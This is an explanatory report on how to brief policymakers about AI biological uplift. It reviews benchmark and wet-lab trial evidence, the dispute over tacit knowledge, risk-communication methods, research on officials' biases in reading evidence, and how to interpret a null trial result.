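# Communicating AI biological uplift to policymakers: what research on uncertain threats offers

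## What AI uplift is and why the evidence on it points two ways

AI biological uplift is how much an AI system improves people's performance at biological work, compared with working without it. These systems are mostly large language models (LLMs), such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, which learn from text to answer questions and carry out tasks. Much of biology is dual-use, meaning that the same skills can be used in medicine or to cause harm. Since about 2023, governments and AI companies have worried that LLMs might give these skills to people who lack them.

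Anyone briefing policymakers on AI biological uplift has to explain two findings that seem to conflict. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial, in which novices with LLMs were not significantly more likely to complete the main tasks than novices with only the internet. Meanwhile, LLMs' scores on written biology tests have risen steeply and now exceed those of most human experts.

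### What uplift compares

Any estimate of uplift depends on the comparison group, which is usually people with only the internet. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) use the term "marginal risk" for the increase in risk over what existing tools already allow. They show why the comparison matters with a 2023 exercise in which small groups of students with no scientific training used LLMs to plan a biological attack. The organisers concluded that LLMs would make dangerous agents widely accessible, but no group had used the internet alone, so nobody could tell how much of the material an ordinary search would have found. Two 2024 studies, by RAND with 45 participants and by OpenAI with 100, included an internet-only group and found no significant uplift in planning, but they tested models that developers have since replaced.

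A comparison group without AI is getting harder to assemble. To keep their internet group free of LLMs, Hong and colleagues had to block the AI summaries that search engines now place above their results. A company about to release a model may also want a different baseline, the models already on the market. The uplift over those can be small even when the uplift over a search engine is large.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that biological misuse is already possible without AI, even for non-experts, and recommends assessing each combination of user and tool separately. The most important division among users is between novices and experts. Novice uplift increases the number of people who can do something at all, whereas expert uplift extends what trained people can attempt. *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (Federation of American Scientists,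 2026) calls these diffusion and amplification, and treats them as separate dynamics that may call for different policies. A finding about one group does not apply to the other without further argument.

### Three kinds of evidence

In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) proposes reading AI safety evaluations the way scientists read papers, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims the measurement supports. Those questions are a fairly good way to sort the evidence on uplift.

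A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which researchers score AI models. It is quick to run, and anyone can repeat it on the next model. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to an essay by one of the trial's co-authors, published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Benchmarks were most useful to safety assessors while models were failing them. A model that cannot answer the questions is unlikely to be able to coach someone through the work, so a low score was decent evidence of low risk. A high score is much weaker evidence of high risk, because laboratory work takes more than knowledge.

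Scores also depend heavily on the tasks in the benchmark. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 decision points from real laboratory records and asked AI agents to choose the next experiment. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about two in five of the grading criteria. One-sentence hints showed that the models often had the relevant knowledge but had failed to apply it to untidy records. In *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026), OpenAI similarly acknowledges that benchmarks that use figures from scientific papers may leave out the failed experiments and ambiguous images of ordinary laboratory work.

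To study uplift on written or computer tasks, researchers give one group of people an LLM and another only the internet, then compare their answers or plans. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), LLM access raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. A result like that is good evidence that untrained people can get correct information out of a model, but not that they could act on it. OpenAI attached the same caution to its own 2024 study.

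In a wet-lab trial, participants do physical laboratory work and assessors judge what they produce. This comes closest to measuring the ability that worries policymakers, but it is slow and expensive. According to the METR essay, the 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year to prepare; four new frontier models came out while it was running. The few earlier hands-on studies were short or had ten or fewer participants. Even a large wet-lab trial tests only some of the abilities needed to cause harm. Hong and colleagues supplied an equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials, and they tested skills as separate tasks, so even participants who succeeded at every task had not shown that they could set up a laboratory or run a whole project.

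### Why the results diverge

Part of the gap comes from who asks the questions. Experts write most benchmark questions, using technical vocabulary and including the details needed for an answer. A novice first has to notice that there is something to ask, then describe it, then judge whether the reply makes sense. Hong and colleagues think this may explain much of the difference between their result and the benchmarks. They also suspect that participants did not use the models as well as they could have. Even after four hours of training, 40 per cent of the LLM group never uploaded an image. But heavier users did no better on the one task with enough data to check, so lack of practice with LLMs is probably not the whole explanation.

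The other candidate is tacit knowledge, the philosopher Michael Polanyi's term for skill that people learn only by doing and cannot fully put into words. Participants in both groups of the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, as one would expect if people needed to see the hard part done.

How high a barrier tacit knowledge poses is still disputed. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that it is very high, and that analysts underrate it because they treat it as a set of tips that a chatbot could write down. On this account, some of the knowledge is personal and half-conscious, some belongs to a team and is lost when the team disperses, and some lies in an organisation's habits. The main evidence is historical. A Soviet weapons plant received full protocols and samples from the institute that designed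 a weapon, but still needed five years to produce the weapon, and succeeded only after the designers came to work alongside the staff. On this view, even accurate instructions from an AI would be like those protocols, which were not enough on their own.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), writing for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, respond in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision and in weeks without, while diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They accept that expert judgment is a real barrier, but object to counting routine bench skill as part of it and then treating inexperience as a form of security. The Soviet case does not really answer this objection, since it concerned production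 by an industrial programme. Much of the disagreement is about which skills a given harm would require.

In November 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) presented a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND of the LLM group's transcripts and notebooks from the trial. It adds no new participants but changes the interpretation of one step. One of the laboratory tasks began with a choice of materials that participants could make on screen. The original analysis counted 56 people in the LLM group as having requested the right materials, and only 12 of them succeeded, which made hands-on work look like the obstacle. The notebooks show that many had requested both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people began the hands-on step with a choice that could have worked, which raises the success rate from 21 to 41 per cent. The new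 figure is an upper estimate, since those who chose badly might have failed at the bench anyway.

Many of the wrong choices followed wrong advice from the models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions, but it would take another trial to learn what novices could do with these models. The finding still matters for explaining the original trial. If bad advice held the novices back, that obstacle shrinks with each release, whereas hands-on skill improves only as fast as people practise. Both contributed to the trial's main result, in proportions nobody has measured.

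### The dispute over what to conclude

Peppin and colleagues reviewed the public evidence at the end of 2024 and concluded that it did not support the popular concern about AI and biological risk. None of the studies that compared AI with the internet had found a statistically significant uplift. Information is also an early step in a process that runs from malicious intention through design and production to release, and no study had connected better information to success in later steps. They asked for research on the whole process and for more precise threat models that state who might do what and how AI would help them. They did not claim that later models would be harmless. The studies they reviewed were few and small, as their own criticism of the methods implies, so the lack of significant results is poor evidence that AI gives no uplift.

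Brent and McKelvey (2025) take the opposite view in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND. They argue that assessors have relied on inadequate benchmarks and on tacit knowledge as a barrier, and that the resulting false sense of security makes the use of biological weapons more likely. Drawing on past cases, including a lone attacker who taught himself complex chemical synthesis, they identify the elements of success in technical projects and argue that an LLM can describe these in words. They then questioned three models from 2024 and judged the guidance accurate. This is evidence about the quality of the advice, but it does not show how well a novice would have done with it or how much of it was available on the internet.

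The two papers disagree about tacit knowledge and about who bears the burden of proof. Peppin and colleagues want the link between information and harm demonstrated before policy rests on it, whereas Brent and McKelvey fear that officials will be reassured by the lack of a demonstration. The 2025 trial does not settle the dispute. If accurate instructions were nearly sufficient, the LLM group should have done clearly better, and it did not. But only nine people across both groups finished the main sequence of tasks, too few to rule out a moderate benefit. The METR essay reports that the result surprised most of the experts and led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. It also urges AI companies to have safeguards ready before any trial shows an urgent need for them.

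Others argue that novice trials measure the wrong people. Past attackers were often not novices. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees in science, and the FBI attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a researcher at a US Army laboratory. Trained people know what to ask and can spot a bad answer, so they should benefit from a better model sooner, and a policy triggered only by novices' success would come late. The counterargument is that there are far more novices. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that about 30,000 people worldwide have the relevant skills and access to materials. If one person in a million wanted to cause mass death, there would be 8,000 such people in a world of eight billion, but an average of only 0.03 people among the 30,000. This calculation assumes that motive and training are unrelated, and it leaves out the chance of success, which would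 be very low for nearly all of the 8,000.

So results from one group can't be assumed to hold for the other, and there is little evidence on experts doing laboratory work. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that working researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. That report covers ordinary science, though. Trials closer to the security question are difficult to run, according to the METR essay, because expert teams are hard to recruit, success at novel research is hard to define, and the work needs stricter oversight.

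### Deep uncertainty and the usual comparisons

Specialists use the term deep uncertainty for situations like this, in which experts cannot agree on a model of the threat or on the probabilities to put into it. An insurer pricing house fires does not know which houses will burn, but has a long record of fires and an accepted way of reasoning from it. With AI uplift, experts disagree even about the main barrier to an attack. Those who think it is information will put a different probability on an attack from those who think it is skill, and averaging the two numbers would hide the reason they differ. It is also unclear how benchmark scores relate to laboratory ability. In autumn 2026 the University of Virginia announced a $3.4 million grant to study this, in *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*. After a meeting of more than 50 experts, the Federation of American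 Scientists warned policymakers not to assume that impressive output from a model means real capability, or that today's bottlenecks will last.

Pandemics, climate change and terrorism are the usual comparisons because officials have had to act on each while experts were still arguing. Early in a pandemic, cases may be doubling before anyone knows how deadly the disease is. For decades, climate projections have agreed on the direction of change but differed on its size, and governments must spend money long before the worst of the damage. Terrorists hide and adapt, so a quiet year may mean good protection, luck, or that nobody tried. Weather forecasters face much shallower uncertainty because they learn within days whether they were right, which also makes weather a good field for testing how people respond to forecasts and warnings.

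Unlike all four, AI uplift has no comparable record of past events to learn from, and the technology changes faster than researchers can study it. One participant in the Federation's meeting observed that the research shaping policymakers' understanding in 2025 was published in 2024 and tested models built in 2022.

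## Finding out what the decision-maker needs to know

Research on risk communication suggests that briefers start from the choice the official has to make. For AI and biology, the main options are to pay for more trials, require safeguards from AI companies, or wait. A fact belongs in the briefing if learning it was false might change the official's choice. There is enough evidence and disagreement to fill an official's hour with benchmark scores, trial results and the dispute about tacit knowledge, but many true and interesting details would not affect the choice.

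A new trial helps an official decide only if some possible result would change what the official does next. Someone who would require safeguards whatever the researchers found does not need the trial to decide. Someone who would act on the result needs to know which models the researchers would test, how soon they could report, and whether they could recruit enough people to detect an effect that matters. An official who is leaning towards safeguards needs to know whether they stop people who try to get round them, how much they hinder legitimate researchers, and whether someone refused by one company could get the same help from another. An official who would rather wait mostly needs to compare how fast models improve with how long it takes to bring in a rule. Benchmark scores help a little with that comparison and hardly at all with the other questions.

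### The mental models method

The mental models method, developed at Carnegie Mellon University about 30 years ago, is a procedure for working out what an audience needs to hear. A mental model is a person's own picture of how something works. In *Our Mental Models Approach*, a chapter of their book *Risk Communication*, Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues (2001) start from the rule that a message should contain what people need to know and don't already know. They think communicators break this rule remarkably often, typically by asking technical experts what to tell people and then having colleagues approve the draft, and that they blame the audience when it misses the point.

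*Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public* (2023), by Kara Morgan (not the Morgan of the book) and Baruch Fischhoff, outlines the steps. A team first talks to members of the audience about their goals and options, then asks scientists what they know that bears on those options. It combines the answers into an expert model, which is an influence diagram showing the factors that affect the outcome. An arrow joins two factors if knowing one should change your prediction of the other, as knowing a patient's age changes the prediction of severe COVID-19.

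Researchers then hold open-ended interviews with people from the audience, covering the topics in the diagram but letting people describe them in their own words. In a study of radon, a radioactive gas that can collect in houses, interviewees assumed that it was a lasting contaminant like toxic waste. Householders can readily fix the problem, but people who think it is permanent have little reason to test for it. Interviews also show what the experts have missed. In Kenya, experts wanted farmers to dip poultry carcasses in a disinfectant that would reduce food poisoning, but had not realised that consumers were afraid of the chemicals.

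The team then compares the two models and lists the gaps on both sides. If interviewees raised something the experts had left out, the team adds it to the diagram and finds a specialist on it if the team lacks one. If interviewees lacked or misunderstood something that matters to the decision, the team has to explain it in the draft in a way that connects with what they already believe. Finally, the team tests the draft on readers. The book also includes a questionnaire between the interviews and the draft to check how common each belief is in a large audience, which the briefer can skip when the audience is one person.

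One reply to Kara Morgan and Fischhoff, in *The Limits of Science Communication?* in Issues in Science and Technology, notes how intensive the schedule of meetings seems. That is a fair worry for a national campaign, but for a single official the schedule may mean two or three conversations, some of them with the staff who read the research for that official.

### One official, one rule

The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce biological risks, and to report to the EU AI Office. Suppose an official there must advise on whether to issue stricter guidance on safeguards now, support another trial first, or leave the rules alone for a year.

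The expert model would include the quality of the AI's advice, the user's existing skill, access to a laboratory, the strength of the safeguards, and success in the laboratory. The method was built for risks on which scientists can pool their knowledge in one diagram, but here they disagree about the most important connection, the one between good advice and success in the laboratory. Ouagrham-Gormley would draw it as weak, while Brent and McKelvey would draw it as strong. The briefer should include the connection and mark it as disputed, because a rule triggered by the quality of an AI's advice makes much more sense if the connection is strong.

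The interviewer would ask the official what they have to decide and by when, what they think a biology benchmark measures, and which groups they think the 2025 trial compared. Some gaps in the official's knowledge are easy to guess, but only the interview can confirm them. The official may think the comparison group had no help, when it had the internet, or may take "no significant difference" as proof of no difference. The official may also not know that the participants used models from mid-2025. The scientists' diagram, in turn, probably leaves out what the law allows the Office to demand and how long a change would take.

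Two published sources give some idea of what regulators need. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (October 2026) reports that the Office struggles to compare companies' evaluations because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. It recommends a standard format for reporting uplift, and capability thresholds that companies tie to named responses. *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants at a February 2025 workshop in Paris similarly wanted specific, measurable indicators and "if–then" thresholds, which can work even when nobody can put a number on the whole risk. Neither source replaces the interview, because specialists wrote the GovAI report and the workshop mixed officials with scientists and companies. Workshop participants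 also can't report misunderstandings they don't know they have.

For this official, the draft might leave out most of the benchmarks and explain what the internet group had, which models the participants used, why experts disagree about the disputed arrow, and how well current safeguards work.

### Whether officials read evidence as the public does

Much of the research on communicating risk comes from experiments on students and members of the public. Officials mostly make the same mistakes in the experiments that have tested them, despite having more training and more practice with evidence.

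The clearest case is framing, the effect of describing the same outcome as a gain or a loss. In *Biased Policy Professionals*, Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019) asked 2,878 staff of the World Bank and the UK's Department for International Development to choose between two treatments for a disease that would infect 12,000 people. One treatment had a certain result, and the other was a gamble with the same average result. Some of the staff read that the certain treatment would save 4,000 people, and the rest read that 8,000 would die. In the first group 22 per cent chose the gamble, and in the second 65 per cent did. The original experiment, on students, had found a similar pattern, with 28 and 78 per cent. The "saved" version did not say that everyone else would die, so the two descriptions were not perfectly equivalent.

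Elected politicians respond in the same way. Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave the disease problem to members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel, and to citizens of the same countries. When the outcomes were described as losses instead of gains, the share choosing the gamble rose from 41 to 80 per cent among the 154 politicians and from 36 to 71 per cent among the 1,557 citizens (*Supporting Materials for "Non-Representative Representatives"*). A briefer who describes safeguards only by the harm they prevent, or only by the harm that would follow without them, may therefore steer the choice without meaning to.

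Political views also affect how officials read a table. Banuri and colleagues showed respondents a small table of results, with numbers chosen so that the obvious shortcuts led to the wrong conclusion. When the labels described a skin cream, 65 per cent read it correctly. When the same numbers described the effect of a minimum wage on the incomes of the poor, only 45 per cent did, which is worse than guessing. Respondents were more likely to read the minimum wage table correctly when it agreed with their views on inequality. AI regulation is also political, so a briefer should expect a similar effect.

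Discussion helped with at most one of these problems. Banuri and colleagues had 81 of the department's economists answer alone and then again in pairs. Accuracy on the minimum wage table rose by 12 per cent, although some of that could be practice, since everyone had seen the question before. The framing effect did not shrink. The researchers suspect this is because the table has a right answer that one partner can show the other, whereas the choice between treatments is a matter of preference.

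### Precision, size and method

Officials also have trouble with the precision of a result. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) tested this on 400 people at the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were government policymakers, and the rest were aid staff and researchers. Each person estimated how likely a programme was to have various effects on school enrolment, saw the results of two hypothetical studies, and then estimated again. Vivalt and Coville randomly varied whether the results were better or worse than the person had expected, and how wide the confidence intervals were. A confidence interval is the range of effects reasonably consistent with the data, so a wide one means the estimate is imprecise.

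The standard for comparison was Bayes' rule, which determines how far a new result should move a belief:

new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (study result − old estimate)

The weight *k* is the variance of the old belief divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the study result, where variance measures uncertainty. Suppose an official expects a gain of 2 points and a study finds 4. If the belief and the study are equally uncertain, *k* is one half and the new estimate should be 3. If the study's variance is four times the belief's, *k* is one fifth and the new estimate should be 2.4.

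Respondents gave more weight to better-than-expected results and allowed too little for the width of the interval. The second finding, which Vivalt and Coville call variance neglect, was statistically significant in only some of their analyses. Answers varied a great deal, and only 55 per cent of the implied weights fell between 0 and 1, where they should all have been. With those cautions, Vivalt and Coville estimated that after six studies a typical respondent would think the programme about 9 per cent more effective than the evidence warranted, with an interval 31 per cent too narrow. They found no significant difference in these biases between policymakers, aid staff and researchers. Policymakers did, however, start out expecting larger effects and were more certain of them, even though they knew less about the programmes.

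So few people finished the main tasks in the 2025 trial that its result is imprecise. An official who overlooks this will be more reassured than the evidence justifies. In a follow-up experiment with 877 online workers, Vivalt and Coville found that people responded more sensibly to sample sizes than to equivalent confidence intervals. Telling officials how few people finished may therefore work better than giving them the interval alone, although none of the participants in that experiment were officials.

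Officials have similar trouble judging the size of a programme's impact. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, asked 191 US federal employees from 22 agencies for the highest cost at which they would fund each of several hypothetical programmes. The descriptions gave the number of people reached, how long the effects lasted and the type of outcome affected, from which the researchers calculated each programme's total impact. The elasticity of the officials' valuations with respect to impact was 0.33, where 1 would mean that valuations rose in proportion to impact. A programme with ten times the impact was therefore worth only about twice as much to them. For members of the public, the elasticity was 0.21, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

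Two simple aids helped. Showing two versions of a programme side by side raised the elasticity by 0.26, and a calculator that converted the total cost into an annual cost per person affected raised it by 0.20. Both worked mainly by lowering the valuations of programmes that achieved little. The improvement did not last once the aid was removed, so a briefer has to supply the comparison every time. For uplift, that means putting the new figure next to a familiar one, such as the result for the same task with only the internet.

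Research methods seem to matter least to policymakers. Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026), in *What policymakers want*, asked 1,713 US local officials to choose between pairs of hypothetical programmes in housing, criminal justice and staff wellbeing. Officials were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect than one with no effect. Using a randomised experiment instead of a focus group added 2.2 points, which was not statistically significant, and raising participants from 20 to 5,000 added 3.2. Officials also rated research as more trustworthy when it found a large effect, even if nothing else about it had changed, which Spohn and colleagues call a halo effect. Only 0.7 per cent of the people they emailed replied, and the sample leaned towards Democrats, so the exact figures may not hold for officials in general.

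If the halo effect carries over, it favours the weaker evidence on uplift. The benchmarks have large, memorable numbers, while the randomised laboratory trial has a null result. An official might remember the benchmarks better and also assume that their methods were better. The briefer should say which study came closer to measuring the ability that worries people, and why.

Evidence can still influence officials. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2020), a study involving 2,150 Brazilian municipalities, found that mayors and other local officials would pay their own money to learn the results of evaluations, and changed their beliefs when they did. Toma and Bell also found that federal employees responded more to a programme's impact when the programme was in their own field.

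### From development programmes to rare catastrophes

The experiments suggest that officials have much the same difficulties as the public with wording, precision and size, so it is reasonable to start by assuming that findings from the public on these points apply to officials too. But Vivalt and Coville's groups differed in their prior beliefs, and a briefer can't infer an official's beliefs about AI from a survey of voters. Their procedure would work well in a mental models interview, where the interviewer would ask officials how much they expect an LLM to help a novice, and how sure they are, before showing them any result.

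Some findings may even reverse for uplift, because a larger effect is good news in a development programme but bad news in an uplift study. If Vivalt and Coville's respondents favoured results because they were pleasant, an official might give too much weight to a welcome null result on uplift. If they were drawn to big effects, the official might instead give too much weight to an alarming study. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because larger effects were always better news.

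The larger difference is that these officials were judging school enrolment, evictions and gambles with moderate odds, whereas an attack using AI would be a rare catastrophe. The disease problem offered a one-in-three chance. Toma and Bell varied the impact of their programmes up to a thousandfold, but told respondents to assume that each would work exactly as described, so they did not have to weigh probability. An official weighing AI rules has to combine a very small and disputed probability with a very large harm, and none of these experiments asked anyone to do that. The choices were also hypothetical, and nearly all the respondents made them alone and quickly, whereas officials who write rules on AI and biology have months to decide and hear from colleagues and lobbyists.

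## Reporting a trial that found no significant difference

The answer to whether AI helps novices in the laboratory rests mostly on one experiment, the 2025 trial that Hong and colleagues ran at Active Site, a research non-profit. The trial found no statistically significant difference between the groups, which is called a null result. Null results are easy to misreport. Some people conclude from this one that AI gives no help and others that the trial failed, but it supports neither conclusion.

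### How the trial worked

The team recruited 153 people in the Boston area who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. Everyone had four hours of training in using LLMs. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 to work with LLMs and the internet, and 76 to work with the internet alone. The LLM group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including those released during the trial. The trial lasted eight weeks, from late June to late August 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions.

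The researchers gave participants goals but no instructions. Participants had to find a method, pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try as often as they liked but could not ask anyone for help. The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid (a warm-up), growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring an amount of RNA. Before the trial began, the team registered its main outcome, which was whether a participant completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The assessors did not know which group a sample came from, and the analysis covered all 153 participants, including the 25 who left early or missed too many sessions.

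Four of the 77 people in the LLM group (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed all three core tasks. The risk ratio, which is the LLM group's rate divided by the internet group's, was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The data are therefore compatible with LLMs cutting a novice's chance of completing the tasks to about a quarter, and with LLMs multiplying it by 2.6.

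| Outcome | LLM group | Internet group | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
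| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

The LLM group did better on four of the five tasks, but every interval in the table includes 1. Growing cells came closest to significance, with a P value of 0.059. If LLMs made no difference, chance alone would produce an advantage at least this large about 6 times in 100. The LLM group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the result for growing cells is statistically significant, at 80 against 63 per cent. Leading a briefing with that figure would be a mistake, because the team tested several outcomes without adjusting for how many there were, and each extra test adds another chance of a fluke. Leaving people out after random assignment can also make the groups less comparable.

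The researchers then divided four of the tasks into smaller steps. More people in the LLM group than in the comparison group completed each of the 22 steps, except the last step in assembling DNA. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who completes a late step has also completed the earlier ones, so an early lead carries through the whole task. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated an 81 to 96 per cent probability, depending on the task, that LLMs helped people get further. That is fairly good evidence that LLMs helped novices start and make progress, but it is still unclear whether more of them would finish.

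### Two intervals that end at 2.62

Because so few people finished, the team added a post-hoc analysis, meaning one it had not planned before the trial. This analysis combined the results of all five tasks using a Bayesian model, which starts with a range of plausible values and revises it using the data. The model estimated that LLMs multiply a novice's chance of success on a "typical" task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

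Two of the trial's intervals happen to have the same upper end, 2.62, and are easy to confuse. The confidence interval for the main outcome, completion of all three core tasks, runs from 0.24 to 2.62 and is based on nine completions. The interval from 0.74 to 2.62 is for success on a single task that nobody in the trial attempted, and it is based on every success and failure in the five tasks that participants did attempt.

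Confidence intervals and credible intervals also have different meanings. If researchers repeated a trial many times and calculated a 95 per cent confidence interval each time, about 95 per cent of them would contain the true value. A 95 per cent credible interval has a 95 per cent probability of containing the true value, if the model and its starting assumptions are right.

The model also estimated a ratio of 1.32 for the three core tasks together, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, its account for general readers, gives this interval as "0.69x to 2.4x". The same trial has produced both 0.79 and 1.32 for the same outcome. The second figure is higher because the model uses results from the individual tasks, on most of which the LLM group did better.

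These numbers are easy to confuse. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a University of Virginia commentary, applies the 1.4-fold figure to "step-by-step advancement", but that figure is for completing a typical task. The pooled estimate is probably the better guide to whether LLMs helped at all, and the team got broadly similar figures from other versions of the statistical model. But the researchers chose the method after seeing how few people had finished, so a briefer should give the registered result first.

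### Why the trial could miss a real benefit

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Hong and colleagues planned for 90 per cent power. From pilot work they assumed that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the LLM group would complete the core tasks, and they needed only about 75 people per group to detect a gap that wide. The work was much harder than they expected. They had assumed that 58.5 per cent of the internet group would assemble the DNA and 42 per cent would produce the virus, but only 18 and 12 per cent did.

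Based on the 6.6 per cent completion rate in the internet group, the researchers estimated that the trial had about 36 per cent power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73 per cent power to detect an odds ratio of 3. An odds ratio of 2 means that the number of people who succeed for each one who fails doubles, which would raise the completion rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent. If LLMs had that effect, a trial of this size would fail to detect it nearly two times in three.

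A standard formula gives the size of trial that would be needed:

people per group = (*a* + *b*)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

*p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two completion rates. For a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level with 80 per cent power, the usual choices, *a* is 1.96 and *b* is 0.84, so the first term is 7.85. If LLMs doubled completion from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, the term in square brackets would be 0.176 and the squared difference 0.00436. To detect that effect, the trial would have needed roughly 320 people per group, or 640 in all, about four times as many as took part.

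The trial's internet group had five completions, so the LLM group would have needed 13 to reach significance on the team's test. Even 10 completions, twice the internet group's total, would have given a result that was "not significant".

More participants would help, and so would a longer trial, since more people would finish. Hong and colleagues suggest longer trials and larger pilot studies. An official asked to fund the next trial should find out what completion rate the planners assume and where they got it.

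### Evidence of no effect

Medical statisticians have complained for decades that null results are misread. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) objected to calling a trial "negative" when it had found no significant difference, because the word implies that the treatments were equally good. They cited a trial of two treatments for internal bleeding that enrolled 100 patients, although the researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800. The trial had a 5 per cent chance of detecting the difference that the researchers considered worthwhile. The researchers still concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although the confidence interval allowed a gap of up to 20 percentage points in cure rates.

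This mistake can do serious harm. Only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks had shown a significant effect, but researchers who pooled all 24 found that the drugs reduced deaths by 22 per cent. Altman and Bland blame the long delay in recognising the value of streptokinase, the main drug in those trials, on the lack of significant results in most of them.

To show that an effect is negligible, researchers need an equivalence test, which Hoenig and Heisey (2001) explain in *The Abuse of Power*. They first choose a margin, the largest effect they would call negligible. They then check whether the data contradict the assumption that the effect is at least as large as the margin, whereas an ordinary test starts by assuming that there is no effect. The simplest way is to calculate a 90 per cent confidence interval and check that all of it lies inside the margin, which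 amounts to a test at the 5 per cent level.

For uplift, only the upper end of the interval matters, because an official worried about misuse does not mind if LLMs slow novices down. The difference in completion between the two groups was −1.4 percentage points (95 per cent interval −9.9 to 6.9). If officials had said beforehand that they could tolerate a gain of up to 10 points, the trial would have met that standard, but it would not have met a standard of 5 points. Nobody had set a margin, and choosing one after seeing the interval would let people pick the answer they wanted. Hong and colleagues note that there is no agreement on how much novice uplift is meaningful. That is partly a policy question, and officials could answer it before the next trial starts.

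After a null result, people often ask how much power the study had. Hoenig and Heisey think this is usually the wrong question. A common practice is to calculate "observed power", the power the study would have had if the true effect were exactly the one observed. They show that this number depends entirely on the P value. For a simple one-sided test, a result exactly at the 5 per cent threshold has an observed power of 50 per cent, and weaker results have less. In this trial, where the LLM group did slightly worse, observed power would be only one or two per cent, which adds nothing to the P value.

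Hong and colleagues calculated their 36 per cent figure differently, using an effect size they chose themselves. Hoenig and Heisey also object to treating high power for a chosen effect as evidence that the effect is absent, although some readers, such as Replication Index in *The Abuse of Hoenig and Heisey* (2016), take their article's target to be power based on a single test's own observed effect. In their example, a study had 97 per cent power to detect a certain effect and did not find it, yet that effect still lies inside the confidence interval. They advise looking at the interval. The 36 per cent figure helps explain why the trial's interval is so wide and is useful for planning another trial, but the interval shows which effects are still possible.

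### What the trial rules out, and whether it should lower concern

The results rule out anything like the gain of 21.6 percentage points that the team had planned to detect, and make a gain of more than about 7 points unlikely. These figures apply to the completion rate of novices working in an equipped laboratory for eight weeks with models from mid-2025. But only 6.6 per cent succeeded without LLMs, so a gain of 7 points would double the rate. The trial is therefore more reassuring about the difference between the two groups' completion rates than about their ratio.

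The nine people who finished provide some evidence against a doubling, but not much. If LLMs made no difference, the chance that four of the nine would come from the LLM group and five from the internet group is about 24 per cent. If LLMs doubled a novice's chance of finishing, it is about 10 per cent, and if they tripled it, about 4 per cent. The result is therefore roughly two and a half times as likely if LLMs had no effect as if they doubled the chance, which should make someone who expected a doubling somewhat less confident.

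How far the trial should lower concern therefore depends on what someone believed before. Anyone who had assumed that high benchmark scores meant large gains in the laboratory should have changed their mind a lot, as several people did according to the METR essay. Someone who expected a modest benefit has learned much less, since the pooled estimate of 1.42 is a modest benefit. The essay also rightly points out that the internet group provides a figure for how well novices do without AI, which experts had disagreed about. That figure will make it easier to judge what a gain of, say, 15 points in a future trial means.

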